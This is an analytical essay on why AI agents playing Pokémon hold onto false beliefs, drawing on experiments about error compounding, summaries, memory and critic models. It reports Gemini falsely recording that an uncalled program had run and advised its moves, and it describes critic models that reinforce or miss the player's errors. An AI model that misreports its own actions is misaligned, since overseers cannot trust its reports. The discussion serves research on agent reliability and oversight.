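Several people in the discussion under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* objected that human players also get stuck on false assumptions. One commenter, playing Pokémon Red at eight or nine, could not get out of the first room. To leave, the player has to stand on a carpet and press down. Enough players had the same trouble that the remake, FireRed, made the carpet stick out of the room a little.

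One commenter had collected other cases from an online thread. One player mistook the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall and wandered around, assuming he was lost. Another reached Mt. Moon, saw all his Pokémon faint, thought he had lost the game for good and deleted his save file. A third, playing the later games Ruby and Sapphire, mistook a bridge for a wall and took a long time to discover that he could walk under it. The commenter added that adults who don't normally play video games often get stuck in the introductory levels, because designers rely on conventions that only regular players know. Another commenter pointed out that developers test games repeatedly to stop people from getting stuck, so a game that feels intuitive has been adjusted to suit human players.

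These are the same kind of false belief as Claude's. The boy who deleted his file misread a blackout, as Claude did at Mt. Moon.

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* compared Claude unfavourably with a six-year-old. Its author defended the comparison by arguing that human players get unstuck sooner because they try new things, follow more consistent strategies and learn more from their mistakes. Another commenter had played Pokémon and other games as a child without knowing any English, pressing buttons to see what they did. After failing about five times in much the same way, he would begin to suspect that something was wrong and try something different.

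His own experience shows the limits of this habit. He once used a healing potion on a Pokémon already at full health, saw no effect and concluded that potions, or perhaps all items, did nothing. He kept that belief until he happened to notice a change or became desperate enough to try everything. The ambiguous test had discouraged him from running a better one. He was still confident that he had wasted far fewer actions than Claude.

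His five failures are hard to compare with o3's 800 actions because one attempt can take many actions. Claude's Dig loop is a fairer comparison, since each of its more than 100 trips was a complete failed attempt. That is far more than five, even if he failed more often as a child than he remembers.

People who get stuck also have options that models such as Claude lacked. The commenter who could not leave the first room said that he asks someone else or searches the internet when he is stuck, and that as a child he could cry until his mother helped. Some players quit. One commenter had a Japanese copy of Pokémon Silver, and when a character he couldn't understand blocked a bridge, he gave up until he got the American version. The usual figure of 26 hours for a human to finish Pokémon Red excludes everyone who quit, so it overstates how good people are at getting unstuck. Someone suggested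 streaming a six-year-old playing without help, which would have been a much better comparison than anyone's recollections.

*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* argues that a human with the same difficulties would have given up long before Claude got through them. Viewers repeatedly declared the run doomed, only for Claude to stumble into the solution. That patience helps when the plan is sound or luck can solve the problem, but it removes one of the pressures that make a bored or frustrated person question an assumption.

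Later versions of Claude changed course sooner. Opus 4.5 more often noticed repeated events within its context, and Opus 4.7 was quicker still to try something else. But Opus 4.7 also left dungeons it could have solved by staying, and it lost time travelling back and forth between them. Trying something different after five failures is a good rule when the belief is false, but it can send a player away from the right place when the belief is true and the puzzle is merely hard.

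## Experiments on whether models build on their own earlier errors

In the playthroughs, false statements and long detours appear together, but this does not prove that the statements caused the detours. After Claude falsely wrote in its notes that it had crossed Mt. Moon, it kept losing battles on purpose. A model confused enough to write that might have played just as badly without the note. Testing this would require comparing many runs with the false sentence in Claude's notes to many runs without it. The Pokémon projects did not do this, but researchers have made similar comparisons on shorter tasks, which they can run many more times.

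The explanation of the Pokémon errors has three steps: a model writes down a guess as a fact, later rereads it and acts on it, and fails to revise it when evidence contradicts it. In Cloos and colleagues' island experiment, agents did better after the researchers deleted a false belief from the agents' files, which supports the second step. Other experiments test the steps in different ways, but none covers all three over a long run.

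### Wrong answers in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The context listed common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

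Some of this is ordinary compounding. If a model gets each step right independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. That chance falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is about 69 steps for *p* = 0.99 and 693 for *p* = 0.999. But the models also got worse at individual turns as the task went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not make later turns count as wrong.

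The models might have got worse because the context was longer or because it contained their own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a fully correct history, so length alone hardly affected them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and relate it to a 2023 paper by Muru Zhang and colleagues on how hallucinations snowball.

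Qwen3's "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the preceding text. Another possible reason they give is that the history left out the models' earlier reasoning, which may have led them to approach each turn more independently. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, but removing old turns from the context helped.

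This seems to conflict with the persistent false beliefs seen in Pokémon runs, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also reason before they act. One difference is that the dictionary and all the earlier words stayed in the context in the experiment, so a model could ignore its old answers and recalculate the total. A model playing Pokémon often has to rely on its earlier statements because the harness has cleared the screenshots they were based on. Sinha and colleagues also did not run the wrong-history test on Claude, Gemini or GPT models. They measured only how many additions those models could do in a single turn, which was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

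The experiment is strong evidence for a basic form of the rereading link, since the researchers changed only the earlier answers and accuracy changed with them. But it shows that mistakes make further mistakes more likely, not that a single false statement can last for days. It also didn't test the writing and revision links, because the models had no notes to write and received no evidence that an earlier total was wrong.

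### Actions mistaken for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why a model might trust its earlier actions too much. A sequence model learns to predict what comes next in a record, and it can act by predicting the next action and then carrying it out. The paper argues that an agent that works this way can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task.

Suppose a model learns from records of human players standing outside Mt. Moon, half of whom have already crossed it. Those who have crossed walk away from the cave 90 per cent of the time, and those who have not do so 10 per cent of the time. When a recorded player walks away, the model can infer with 90 per cent confidence that the player has crossed, because the player knew whether they had crossed and acted on that knowledge.

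Now the model plays the game itself without knowing which side of the mountain it is on. It happens to walk away, but the move is not evidence of where it is, so its confidence that it has crossed should stay at 50 per cent. If it interprets its own move as it would a human player's, its confidence rises to 90 per cent. After a second such move, it reaches 0.81/0.82, or about 99 per cent. The mistake resembles counting a reread note as new evidence, except that the model is counting its own behaviour.

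The paper's remedy is to treat an action as an intervention, so that the agent learns from the action's effects but not from having chosen it. The problem arises only when something hidden from the model influenced the actions in its training records. This could easily be true of walkthroughs and recordings by people who know the game. But the argument applies to a model that only imitates its records, and further training can change how a model uses its own actions. The argument provides a possible mechanism for the rereading link but does not show that this mechanism operated in Mt. Moon.

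### How guesses get into summaries

Summaries often contain plans as well as a record of what happened. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 sets of instructions for writing summaries from widely used agent systems, and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps. They then examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working on everyday tasks in simulated apps. They called an entry unsupported if neither the apps' output nor the previous summary established it. Of the entries recording exact identifiers, 3.4 per cent were unsupported, compared with 67.7 per cent of the to-do items. These figures are upper limits, because the automatic judge tended to count doubtful entries as unsupported.

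In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary turned this into a to-do item to send the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 were not supported by any output, and 3 contradicted an output.

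An agent usually acts on some plan, so tracing a failure to a summary entry doesn't prove that the entry caused it. Better evidence comes from an experiment that removed unsupported entries before the agent saw them. Across two models and two sets of tasks, this raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent. The result supports both the claim that agents write unsupported entries and the claim that rereading them contributes to failure.

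Only 20.5 per cent of the unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3 per cent were still there three summaries later. Each summary still had about four of them because the model kept writing new ones. This complicates the idea of context poisoning as a false statement copied from summary to summary. If Gemini's summaries worked the same way, removing TEA from its goals once would not have been enough, because Gemini could have come up with the idea again. But the tasks in this experiment took about 19 steps on average, so the results cannot show whether an error would survive for thousands of steps.

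In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied how tentative statements become confident ones. Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. In a set of invented conversations, someone mentioned that Alice was an administrator, and she later lost those rights. Both products recorded the change when the conversation included it, but when it happened elsewhere, they kept an unqualified statement that she had been promoted, with nothing to mark it as out of date. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests using one product's memory and 12 of 16 using the other's.

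Kwon also put differently worded versions of the false claim directly into the context. Claude Sonnet wrongly approved 81 per cent of requests when Alice's clearance was given as "admin", and none when she was described as "probably" an admin. Three of the other four models still approved some requests with the "probably" wording, but fewer than with the confident wording. Attributing the confident statement to a user did not change Claude Sonnet's approval rate.

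This suggests that recording where a claim came from may not be enough. A note that Claude "thinks" a Pokémon Center is past Mt. Moon might help more than one that gives only the claim's source. Access to a second, reliable source helped most. When three of the models could also check a staff directory, they made the right decision every time. In Pokémon, the location label could have been that second source if the models had trusted it.

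Kwon's results support the writing link, but only for a small set of constructed scenarios. The original remarks also came from users, whereas Claude's notes at Mt. Moon recorded its own conclusions.

### Errors that stay in memory

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens when agents store and reuse their own work. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a computer network. All three ran mainly on GPT-4o mini. For each new task, the agent retrieved the most similar tasks from its memory and used their solutions as examples. The researchers varied which of its own solutions the agent added to its initial memory.

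| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every solution | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Solutions checked against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was clearly worse than storing nothing for two of the agents and made almost no difference for the third. Strict checking helped all three. This comparison alone does not isolate the effect of errors, because the agents also ended up with different numbers of examples.

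A further test with the driving agent did isolate the effect of its own errors. The researchers let the agent retrieve the same stored tasks but replaced its solutions with correct ones, and it immediately did better. When the agent stored every solution, the gap between the two versions widened over time, as would happen if copied errors led to further errors. When solutions were strictly checked before being stored, the gap closed.

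Deleting old examples could also hurt performance. When a language model judged which examples were unhelpful, deleting them lowered the network agent's score from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent. Deletion based on the right answers raised it from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent. Claude similarly misjudged what it still needed when it deleted its true notes on Mt. Moon.

Xiong and colleagues' results support the idea that rereading its own stored errors can lead an agent to make more. However, the software stored the examples automatically, and each task was separate. A bad driving plan did not change the road in the next task, whereas each blackout in Pokémon moved Claude back to the wrong side of the mountain. The agents also did not have to decide whether new evidence contradicted a stored example.

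In Pokémon, the harmful notes were usually conclusions, such as "the cave is cleared". *More Memory, Worse Agents* compared agents that stored the general rules they inferred from past tasks with agents that used such rules once and then discarded them. Discarding the rules gave better results in all four comparisons. On simulated household errands, the gain was 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout but only 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

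In a smaller test in the same paper, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct and a deliberately incorrect version of a set of rules, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks with each. It solved 40 per cent with the correct rules, 20 per cent with the incorrect ones and 23 per cent with none. It therefore solved only about one task fewer with incorrect rules than with no rules, and most of the gap between the correct and incorrect versions came from the help that correct rules gave.

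The evidence that stored errors lead agents to write new ones is weaker still. The researchers called a rule suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings in the paper, rules descended from suspect rules were more often suspect themselves. But the tasks where agents retrieved suspect rules may have been harder, and the researchers don't report the size of each group. It is still unknown whether a long search for something like TEA leads an agent to write new notes that keep the search going.

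### Assumptions that models do not withdraw

To test the revision link, an experimenter has to give a model information that conflicts with something it has already said. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) did this by splitting ordinary instructions into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting might say three hours, but the correct answer is five because he gains only 12 an hour.

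The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and writing summaries. Scores were on average 39 per cent lower when a simulated user revealed an instruction one piece at a time than when the models received the whole instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they did almost as well as with the original text, so the split wording was not the main cause of the drop.

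In programming and mathematics, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and models may answer early more often in conversations that would have gone badly anyway. Successive answers also grew longer, which the researchers think happened because the models kept earlier assumptions and added new material around them. Even the correct programs were 27 per cent longer than those the models wrote from a complete instruction.

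A smaller comparison gives better evidence that the earlier conversation itself did harm. The researchers added a single final message that repeated all the requirements.

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower with the earlier conversation still in the context than when it received the list on its own, and GPT-4o mini scored about 18 points lower. The models' own premature answers are a likely cause, but the user's scattered messages were also in the context, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

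The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others. Laban and colleagues point out that reasoning models wrote responses about a third longer, which left more room for unsupported assumptions. The addition task, by contrast, required no assumptions. Reasoning may help a model ignore its earlier arithmetic without making it give up a mistaken idea of the task, which is closer to the problem in Pokémon.

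Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test on four of the tasks with newer models. GPT-5.2's score fell from above 90 per cent to 48.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell from 94.7 to 60.8. They argue that the models are not at fault, because training rewards helpfulness and so makes it reasonable to guess what a typical user wants. The simulated user does not object to a wrong guess, so the model may take the next message as approval. When another model call rewrote the conversation as one clear request, GPT-5.2's score recovered to 72.6 per cent.

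Pokémon players similarly get no message that TEA doesn't exist. But ambiguity cannot fully explain the drop in scores, because the user has stated every requirement by the last turn, and models do well when they read the same requirements in a single message. Both papers therefore support the revision link, at least over a few turns. Neither tests what happens when the model has written its assumption into lasting notes and can no longer see the conversation that led to it.

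*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had come to link the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On one mathematics problem, the agent identified 61 as the correct answer, then doubled it and answered 122. This is a single illustrative case, but it suggests that finding the right answer may not be enough to make a model abandon a stored rule.

### Newer models and longer tasks

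Recent models still do worse when summaries replace part of their history. In Min and Chen's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1 per cent of one set of tasks with its full history and 76.8 per cent when ordinary summaries replaced older parts of it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took runs in which an agent had succeeded, replaced the context with a summary partway through, and tested whether a model could still finish the task. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of twelve models, at 68.5 per cent, and the average was 56.7 per cent. Some of these attempts might have failed even with the full context, because a model does not always succeed twice at the same task. The scores also do not distinguish failures caused by false statements in a summary from those caused by missing information.

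*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found less cause for concern. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three sets of long tasks, with five ways of shortening the context. None of the alternatives consistently beat the models' ordinary self-written summaries, even when the full earlier context was available in a file. If the summaries had regularly distorted something important, access to the file should have helped, provided the models consulted it. But errors may be easier to correct in programming than in Pokémon, because an agent can reopen its code and run it again, while a player has to walk back to a corridor to check what was there.

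*Vending-Bench* (2025) is closer to the playthroughs in length. In this simulation, an agent runs a vending machine business in which each job is simple, but performance often deteriorates over long runs. Viewers of Claude's stream discussed the benchmark in early 2025 because its "meltdown" loops, from which agents failed to recover, reminded them of Claude's behaviour at Mt. Moon. False records could do similar damage in a business. For example, an agent that recorded a delivery before it arrived would plan around stock it did not have.

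Like the playthroughs, such runs can show a false belief and a decline together, but they don't establish that one caused the other. A later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena several agents compete, each running one machine. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark that covers larger vending operations, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A final balance would not show whether a newer model earned more because it kept better records or because it set better prices.

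## Critics that corrected errors and critics that repeated them

The Pokémon harnesses used critics to catch errors that the player may miss, such as a false note it wrote and keeps acting on. The critic doesn't have to choose the next button, so it may notice that the last hundred moves made no progress. But it can judge only from what the harness shows it, which often includes the player's mistakes.

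### What each critic read

Gemini's critic received more context than the others. Google describes it as another instance of Gemini with the same context as the player. If the player's goals included a false idea about TEA, the critic would therefore receive it too. The critic could also produce the same error independently, because it had the same training.

The anonymous tester in *Research Notes* added a critic after watching models try to enter buildings from every side. He could tell the critic which common failures to look for and how to direct the player.

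An outside observer's post about the first public stream, on the blog michaelyliu6, gives the best account of what Claude's critic read. After Claude wrote a summary and the harness cleared the history, a second model reviewed Claude's knowledge base for inconsistencies, outdated information and missing details, and gave Claude feedback. The post does not say whether this critic also saw screenshots or recent moves, and it notes that the harness later changed.

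| Critic | When it ran | What it read | What it gave the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Every 25 turns | The same context as the player | A critique and a "walkthrough" |
| Claude's, on the first public stream | After each summary | The knowledge base, possibly more | Feedback on the notes |
| The tester's | At each summary | The main conversation | Hints if the player seemed stuck |

In MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), an interview from the first days of the stream, David Hershey says that the harness summarised the history every 30 actions. If the critic ran at every summary, it reviewed Claude's notes about eight times an hour.

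### The two interventions at Mt. Moon

In a single run, Claude's critic worsened one of Claude's mistakes in the Mt. Moon cave and later helped to end it. Claude had wrongly recorded that it had got past the cave. A post on the blog justismills, written while Claude was still stuck, reports that the critic "strongly reinforced" the idea that Claude had beaten the cave and should be able to go straight to Cerulean City. Claude was already losing battles on purpose to get out of the cave, and the critic's advice gave it another reason to continue.

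This is unsurprising if the critic mainly read the notes. Checking for inconsistencies means comparing statements, and Claude had deleted its notes on the cave, which were the most likely to contradict the false claim.

To catch the error, the critic needed evidence from outside the notes, such as a record of the last Pokémon Center Claude had used. The harness may already have cleared that record.

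Later, the critic pointed out that Claude was in a loop. Claude then decided to go through Mt. Moon and reached Cerulean City. One viewer had thought there was practically no chance that Claude would question the belief by itself.

The critic needed correct information about Claude's location to reject the claim that Claude had crossed the mountain. Recognising a loop required only evidence that Claude kept doing the same thing without reaching the city, so a critic can do it even if it shares the player's false belief about the location.

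A loop warning doesn't identify the false belief, though, so Claude could have responded by searching a different stretch of rock wall. Luck may also have helped, since Claude had wandered into the cave many times before and needed to find the exit only once.

The critic probably had many earlier chances to correct the false belief, which may have lasted 11,000 actions. If it still ran every 30 actions, it reviewed Claude's notes around 370 times in that period. The number could be much lower, because Hershey had changed the note system since the first stream.

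### Critics as a source of errors

Google names Gemini's critic and the way Gemini set its goals as sources of the player's fixations. It calls these fixations "not an uncommon occurrence" but gives no count, and no example that shows whether the critic introduced a false idea or repeated one from the player. The critic could have done either, because it wrote its walkthrough from training knowledge while reading the player's context.

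The tester's critic occasionally picked up a hallucination from the main conversation and repeated it as fact. At other times it was very helpful in getting the player out of loops, and he concluded that it helped more than it hurt. His conclusion is an impression from watching many runs, and he reports no counts and no comparison of the same situation with and without the critic.

Google's criticism is compatible with the tester's conclusion, because Gemini's critic may also have helped overall. Google reports that the critic caused some fixations but doesn't report how many it prevented.

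### Why a second reading of the same text adds little

A second opinion is most useful when the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose two reviewers each miss a false statement 30 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of cases. If whatever misleads one always misleads the other, both miss it in 30 per cent of cases, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the probability that both miss it is

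*m*<sup>2</sup> + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. With *m* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.5, both reviewers miss the error 19.5 per cent of the time, about twice as often as independent reviewers would.

Gemini's critic reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns, so each action appeared in about four reviews. These reviews were less independent than they might appear, because the same model wrote them all and successive reviews had three quarters of their actions in common. If each review had a 30 per cent chance of missing an error, four independent reviews would all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time, but four reviews that always failed together would miss it 30 per cent of the time.

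A reader of the justismills post suggested taking a majority vote among several model calls, which the reader thought would eliminate most hallucinations "unless the context is universally contaminated". Nobody reports trying this on the streams, but a calculation shows why the exception is important, assuming that the context determines how likely each call is to be wrong and that the calls are otherwise independent.

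| Chance that one call is wrong | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |

Voting favors the most common answer, so if a false note leads most reviewer calls to a wrong answer, adding more calls makes a wrong result more likely. The player may then become even more confident in the error because several reviewers agreed.

More reviewers can also raise more false alarms. If two independent reviewers each wrongly object to 10 per cent of true statements, 19 per cent of true statements will draw an objection from at least one of them. These false alarms could be harmful in a place like Victory Road, where Claude Opus 4.6 was already becoming less confident in its correct belief that there was a switch.

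### A self-assessment that changed nothing

Some harnesses also prompt the playing model to criticise itself. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from August 2025 in which this failed. Joel Zhang, one of the authors, built Gemini's harness. Gemini was playing Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a modified version of Pokémon Yellow, and was trying to reach the Power Plant with Fly, a move that carries the player's character to a town. The Power Plant is a real location in the game, but Fly cannot go there, so Gemini had hallucinated a way of reaching it.

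Gemini kept overshooting in a menu, so it wrote a small program to work out the right button. It also added an instruction to its memory to use the program and "trust its output". But it called the program incorrectly. The harness would run the program only if Gemini entered "tool" in the list of buttons. Gemini entered "Down" instead, so the harness pressed Down without running the program. Gemini recorded that the program was working and had recommended Down, and it repeated the same faulty call 842 times.

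During the loop, Gemini wrote that it had completed its "mandatory self-assessment", which included an item on untested assumptions and confirmation bias. It correctly identified its belief about the Power Plant as an assumption, wrote that it was "mindful of confirmation bias", and planned to continue through the menu. In the same passage, it treated the program as reliable.

The loop lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. It ended when the menu returned to Lavender Town, where Gemini had started. Gemini concluded that it had seen every destination and that the Power Plant was not among them, then set off on foot. The account does not explain why Gemini took so many turns to go through one list of towns.

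In its self-assessment, Gemini identified the right question but needed the complete list to answer it. Gemini also assumed that the program was running and never checked. A critic with access to the harness's log could have seen that the program had never run.

### Giving the critic different evidence

The reader who proposed voting also suggested asking Claude about its plan with almost no context. Claude would be told where the player wanted to go and how, then asked whether the plan sounded good. The reader expected Claude to resolve the known loops easily from its knowledge of Pokémon, but thought the method would work less well for complex questions or obscure material. Like voting, this was only a suggestion.

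The wording of such a question could introduce the false belief into the fresh context. If Claude asked how to reach Cerulean City "now that I have crossed Mt. Moon", a fresh copy would probably tell it to follow the road. A better question would include Claude's coordinates and the last Pokémon Center it used, and leave out its belief that it had crossed the mountain. Even then, a fresh copy of Gemini might still say that the thirsty guard wants TEA, because it has the same training as the copy playing the game.

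Gemini's pathfinding helper provides some evidence that a separate call can succeed where the player struggles. Google reports that Gemini repeatedly had trouble with layouts where the goal was visible nearby but could be reached only by a long detour. The helper solved one such maze, in the Rocket Hideout, in one attempt, though Google adds that this works only if the context isn't too long. But planning a route is a different task from checking whether a belief is true.

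The revised harness in *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* includes a tool that hands control to a second model, which explores the area systematically with instructions to talk to characters and leave maps. The tool does not tell this model the player's goal, so a false goal cannot keep it searching the same wall.

The same harness has a more careful critic, which works in three stages. It summarises the situation using instructions about which sources to trust, tries to remove inconsistencies from that summary, and then advises the player. Under these instructions, it should almost always trust data from the game's memory, mostly trust its training knowledge, mostly distrust its own vision, and not trust map labels that the model wrote.

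This ranking addresses the mistake with Professor Oak's aide, because all three models knew where Oak first appears. It would not address the mistake about TEA, which came from training knowledge. Removing inconsistencies helps only if the summary still contains a true statement that conflicts with the false one. The developer reports that the harness changes help "somewhat" as a group, so the effect of the new critic alone is unknown.

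A program could check some claims, such as "I have the Card Key", against the game's memory without asking a model. At Mt. Moon, where the location label could not show which side Claude was on, a program with a map could have worked it out from the coordinates. A model given such data may fail to use it. The tester gave models a map of passable squares taken from the game's memory, and almost none of them could turn it into a credible navigation map. The revised harness later supplied the map as plain coordinates, which worked better.

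In a web design task at Anthropic, one agent built a page, and a separate evaluator used the live page and took screenshots before writing its critique. A Pokémon critic with similar direct access, unlike the critics on the streams, could test a supposed door in a copy of the saved game without disturbing the run.

The experiments by Xiong and colleagues and by Kwon also support the use of outside checks, since agents did best when they had the right answer or a second reliable source for comparison.

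### Telling the player what to trust

A harness can also correct the player without a critic. The tester's warning to trust the location label is the clearest success among these remedies, but it corrected only one kind of error, and he reports no counts.

The loop at the Power Plant shows the risk of giving the same authority to text the model writes. Gemini's instruction to trust its program sounded much like the tester's warning about the label. But the tester knew the label came from the game, while Gemini had not checked that its program was running.

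### A reviewer that rewrites the notes

Most of these critics could only advise the player. Karten and colleagues let a reviewer, the Refiner, edit the player's instructions, stored programs, specialised helpers and memory during play. The Refiner checks a stretch of recent play for loops, failed tool calls and stalled goals. It can then update an outdated memory itself, so the correction doesn't depend on the player following its advice.

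The researchers tested the system on the first part of Pokémon Emerald with three Gemini 3 models. In each case, the same model was both player and Refiner. They compared the system with a basic harness that had no memory or Refiner.

With Gemini Pro, the full system reached all 31 milestones at a median cost of $130, while the basic harness reached 98 per cent of them for $215. With the much weaker Flash-Lite, the basic harness reached 20 per cent of the milestones, and every version of the full system reached 3 to 13 per cent at similar or higher cost. Results with Flash, the middle model, were mixed.

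The full system also added memory, programs and helpers, so its results don't isolate the Refiner's effect. The researchers attribute most of the improvement over the basic harness to the stored programs, especially those for navigation. A faulty program often crashes or takes the player to the wrong square, which gives the Refiner something definite to repair, whereas a false note about where the player has been produces no such sign.

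Flash-Lite may have written poor edits or been unable to use good ones. Pairing a Pro Refiner with a Flash-Lite player would help distinguish these explanations. Correcting the memory may also have had limited effect on play, since the players never consulted most of their stored entries.

### Wiping the context

The tester's more drastic idea for o3 was to wipe its entire context every 1,000 steps if it had not left its location, but he did not report trying this. The rule would have missed several known loops. o3's false belief about a Pokémon Center lasted 800 actions, so the wipe would have come too late. At Mt. Moon, Claude left the cave every time it blacked out or used Dig, so the rule might never have triggered. A rule based on new places reached would suit such loops better, but it could also interrupt a player making slow progress on a hard puzzle.

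A wipe would also have to include the notes, goals and summaries, because clearing the recent history had left the false claim about Mt. Moon in place.

That would erase much of what the player had learned. The harness could immediately restore the player's location, team and items from the game's memory. It could also keep Gemini's automatic map, which a program had built from the same memory. But the player would lose hints from characters, its record of failed ideas and its explanations of how puzzles worked. Claude, for example, would have lost the notes that let it return quickly for the Gold Teeth.

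A harness could reduce the loss by archiving old notes and restoring each one only after the player had confirmed it again, but errors that came from training, such as the one about TEA, could still return.

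## Whether the model or its memory system was at fault

Most of the remedies people proposed for Claude's errors were changes to the harness, such as a better critic or an occasional memory wipe. In March 2025, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still losing battles on purpose at Mt. Moon, a blogger following the stream argued that fixing the problem would take a better model, because extra tools would keep giving Claude new ways to fail. A reader replied that a better harness should be enough for a game like Pokémon.

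### The two arguments

The blogger's case runs roughly as follows:

1. At every step, there is some chance that the model picks up a false idea about the game.
2. Memory tools store that idea along with the true ones, and tools meant to catch errors sometimes remove it and sometimes endorse it.
3. Some false ideas lead to results so ambiguous that the model never has to give them up.
4. In a long enough run, the model will therefore get stuck on one of them, and a new tool mostly changes which one.
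5. Only a model with better judgement will reliably get through.

Claude's previous run had ended in a loop in Cerulean City. Hershey responded with a new note system, which Claude used in the next run to record the blackout strategy. The blogger accepted that Claude could win the game trivially if a harness gave it the exact list of buttons to press, but Claude would then not have worked anything out.

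The reply has fewer steps:

1. Claude knew Pokémon well enough to recognise its bad plans, if someone asked about them outside the muddled context.
2. A harness can ask that question automatically and supply facts that the model cannot read from the screen.
3. Help of this kind is general, so the developer does not have to give away the solution to any puzzle.
4. An existing model with a better harness could therefore finish the game.

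Two months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with a stronger harness than Claude's.

The main disagreement is over whether a developer can anticipate enough of the errors. Besides the road around Mt. Moon, Claude at various times believed in an underground passage that did not exist and thought that a bike shop in Cerulean City connected different parts of the town. A developer fixing the error about the road would not have thought of the bike shop. But an automatic map like Gemini's might have helped with both, because it records where the player has been and what lies next to those places.

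### How the early runs bear on them

Claude's two attempts at Mt. Moon are weak evidence for either side. Claude took about 78 hours to get through the cave with the old notes and 69 with the new ones. After Claude got out, the blogger added that the new tools had apparently helped a little overall by making exploration more efficient, despite the blackout strategy. Two attempts are too few to support even that conclusion, since Claude wandered so much that luck could easily account for the nine-hour difference.

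Gemini's success refutes the strongest form of the fourth step in the blogger's argument, because it shows that a model from early 2025 could finish the game with enough support from its harness. It is debatable whether that support was modest, since it included an automatic map, specialist helpers and Zhang's changes during the run. Nobody ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet through the full game in the same harness.

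Gemini also kept making poor decisions. In its second run, it needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the champion. After some defeats, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight back to the Elite Four. A harness can evidently get a model to the end of the game even if the model's judgement remains bad.

The blogger's remedy, a better model, also produced disappointing results that year. Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4's skill at keeping memory files, citing a navigation guide the model had written while playing Pokémon. Yet Opus 4 got no further on the stream than 3.7 Sonnet, and neither did Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5, though they reached the same sticking points faster. Anthropic considered all four of these newer models improvements. Recommending a better model is therefore too vague without specifying what has to improve.

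### The same memory tools with different models

A fairer way to divide the blame is to keep the memory system fixed and change the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports such a comparison on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web. The agents could continue past their context limit by summarising earlier context. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 per cent however much summarising the set-up allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 per cent. The Opus models may also have been better at searching, but that would not explain why extra summarising did not improve Sonnet's score.

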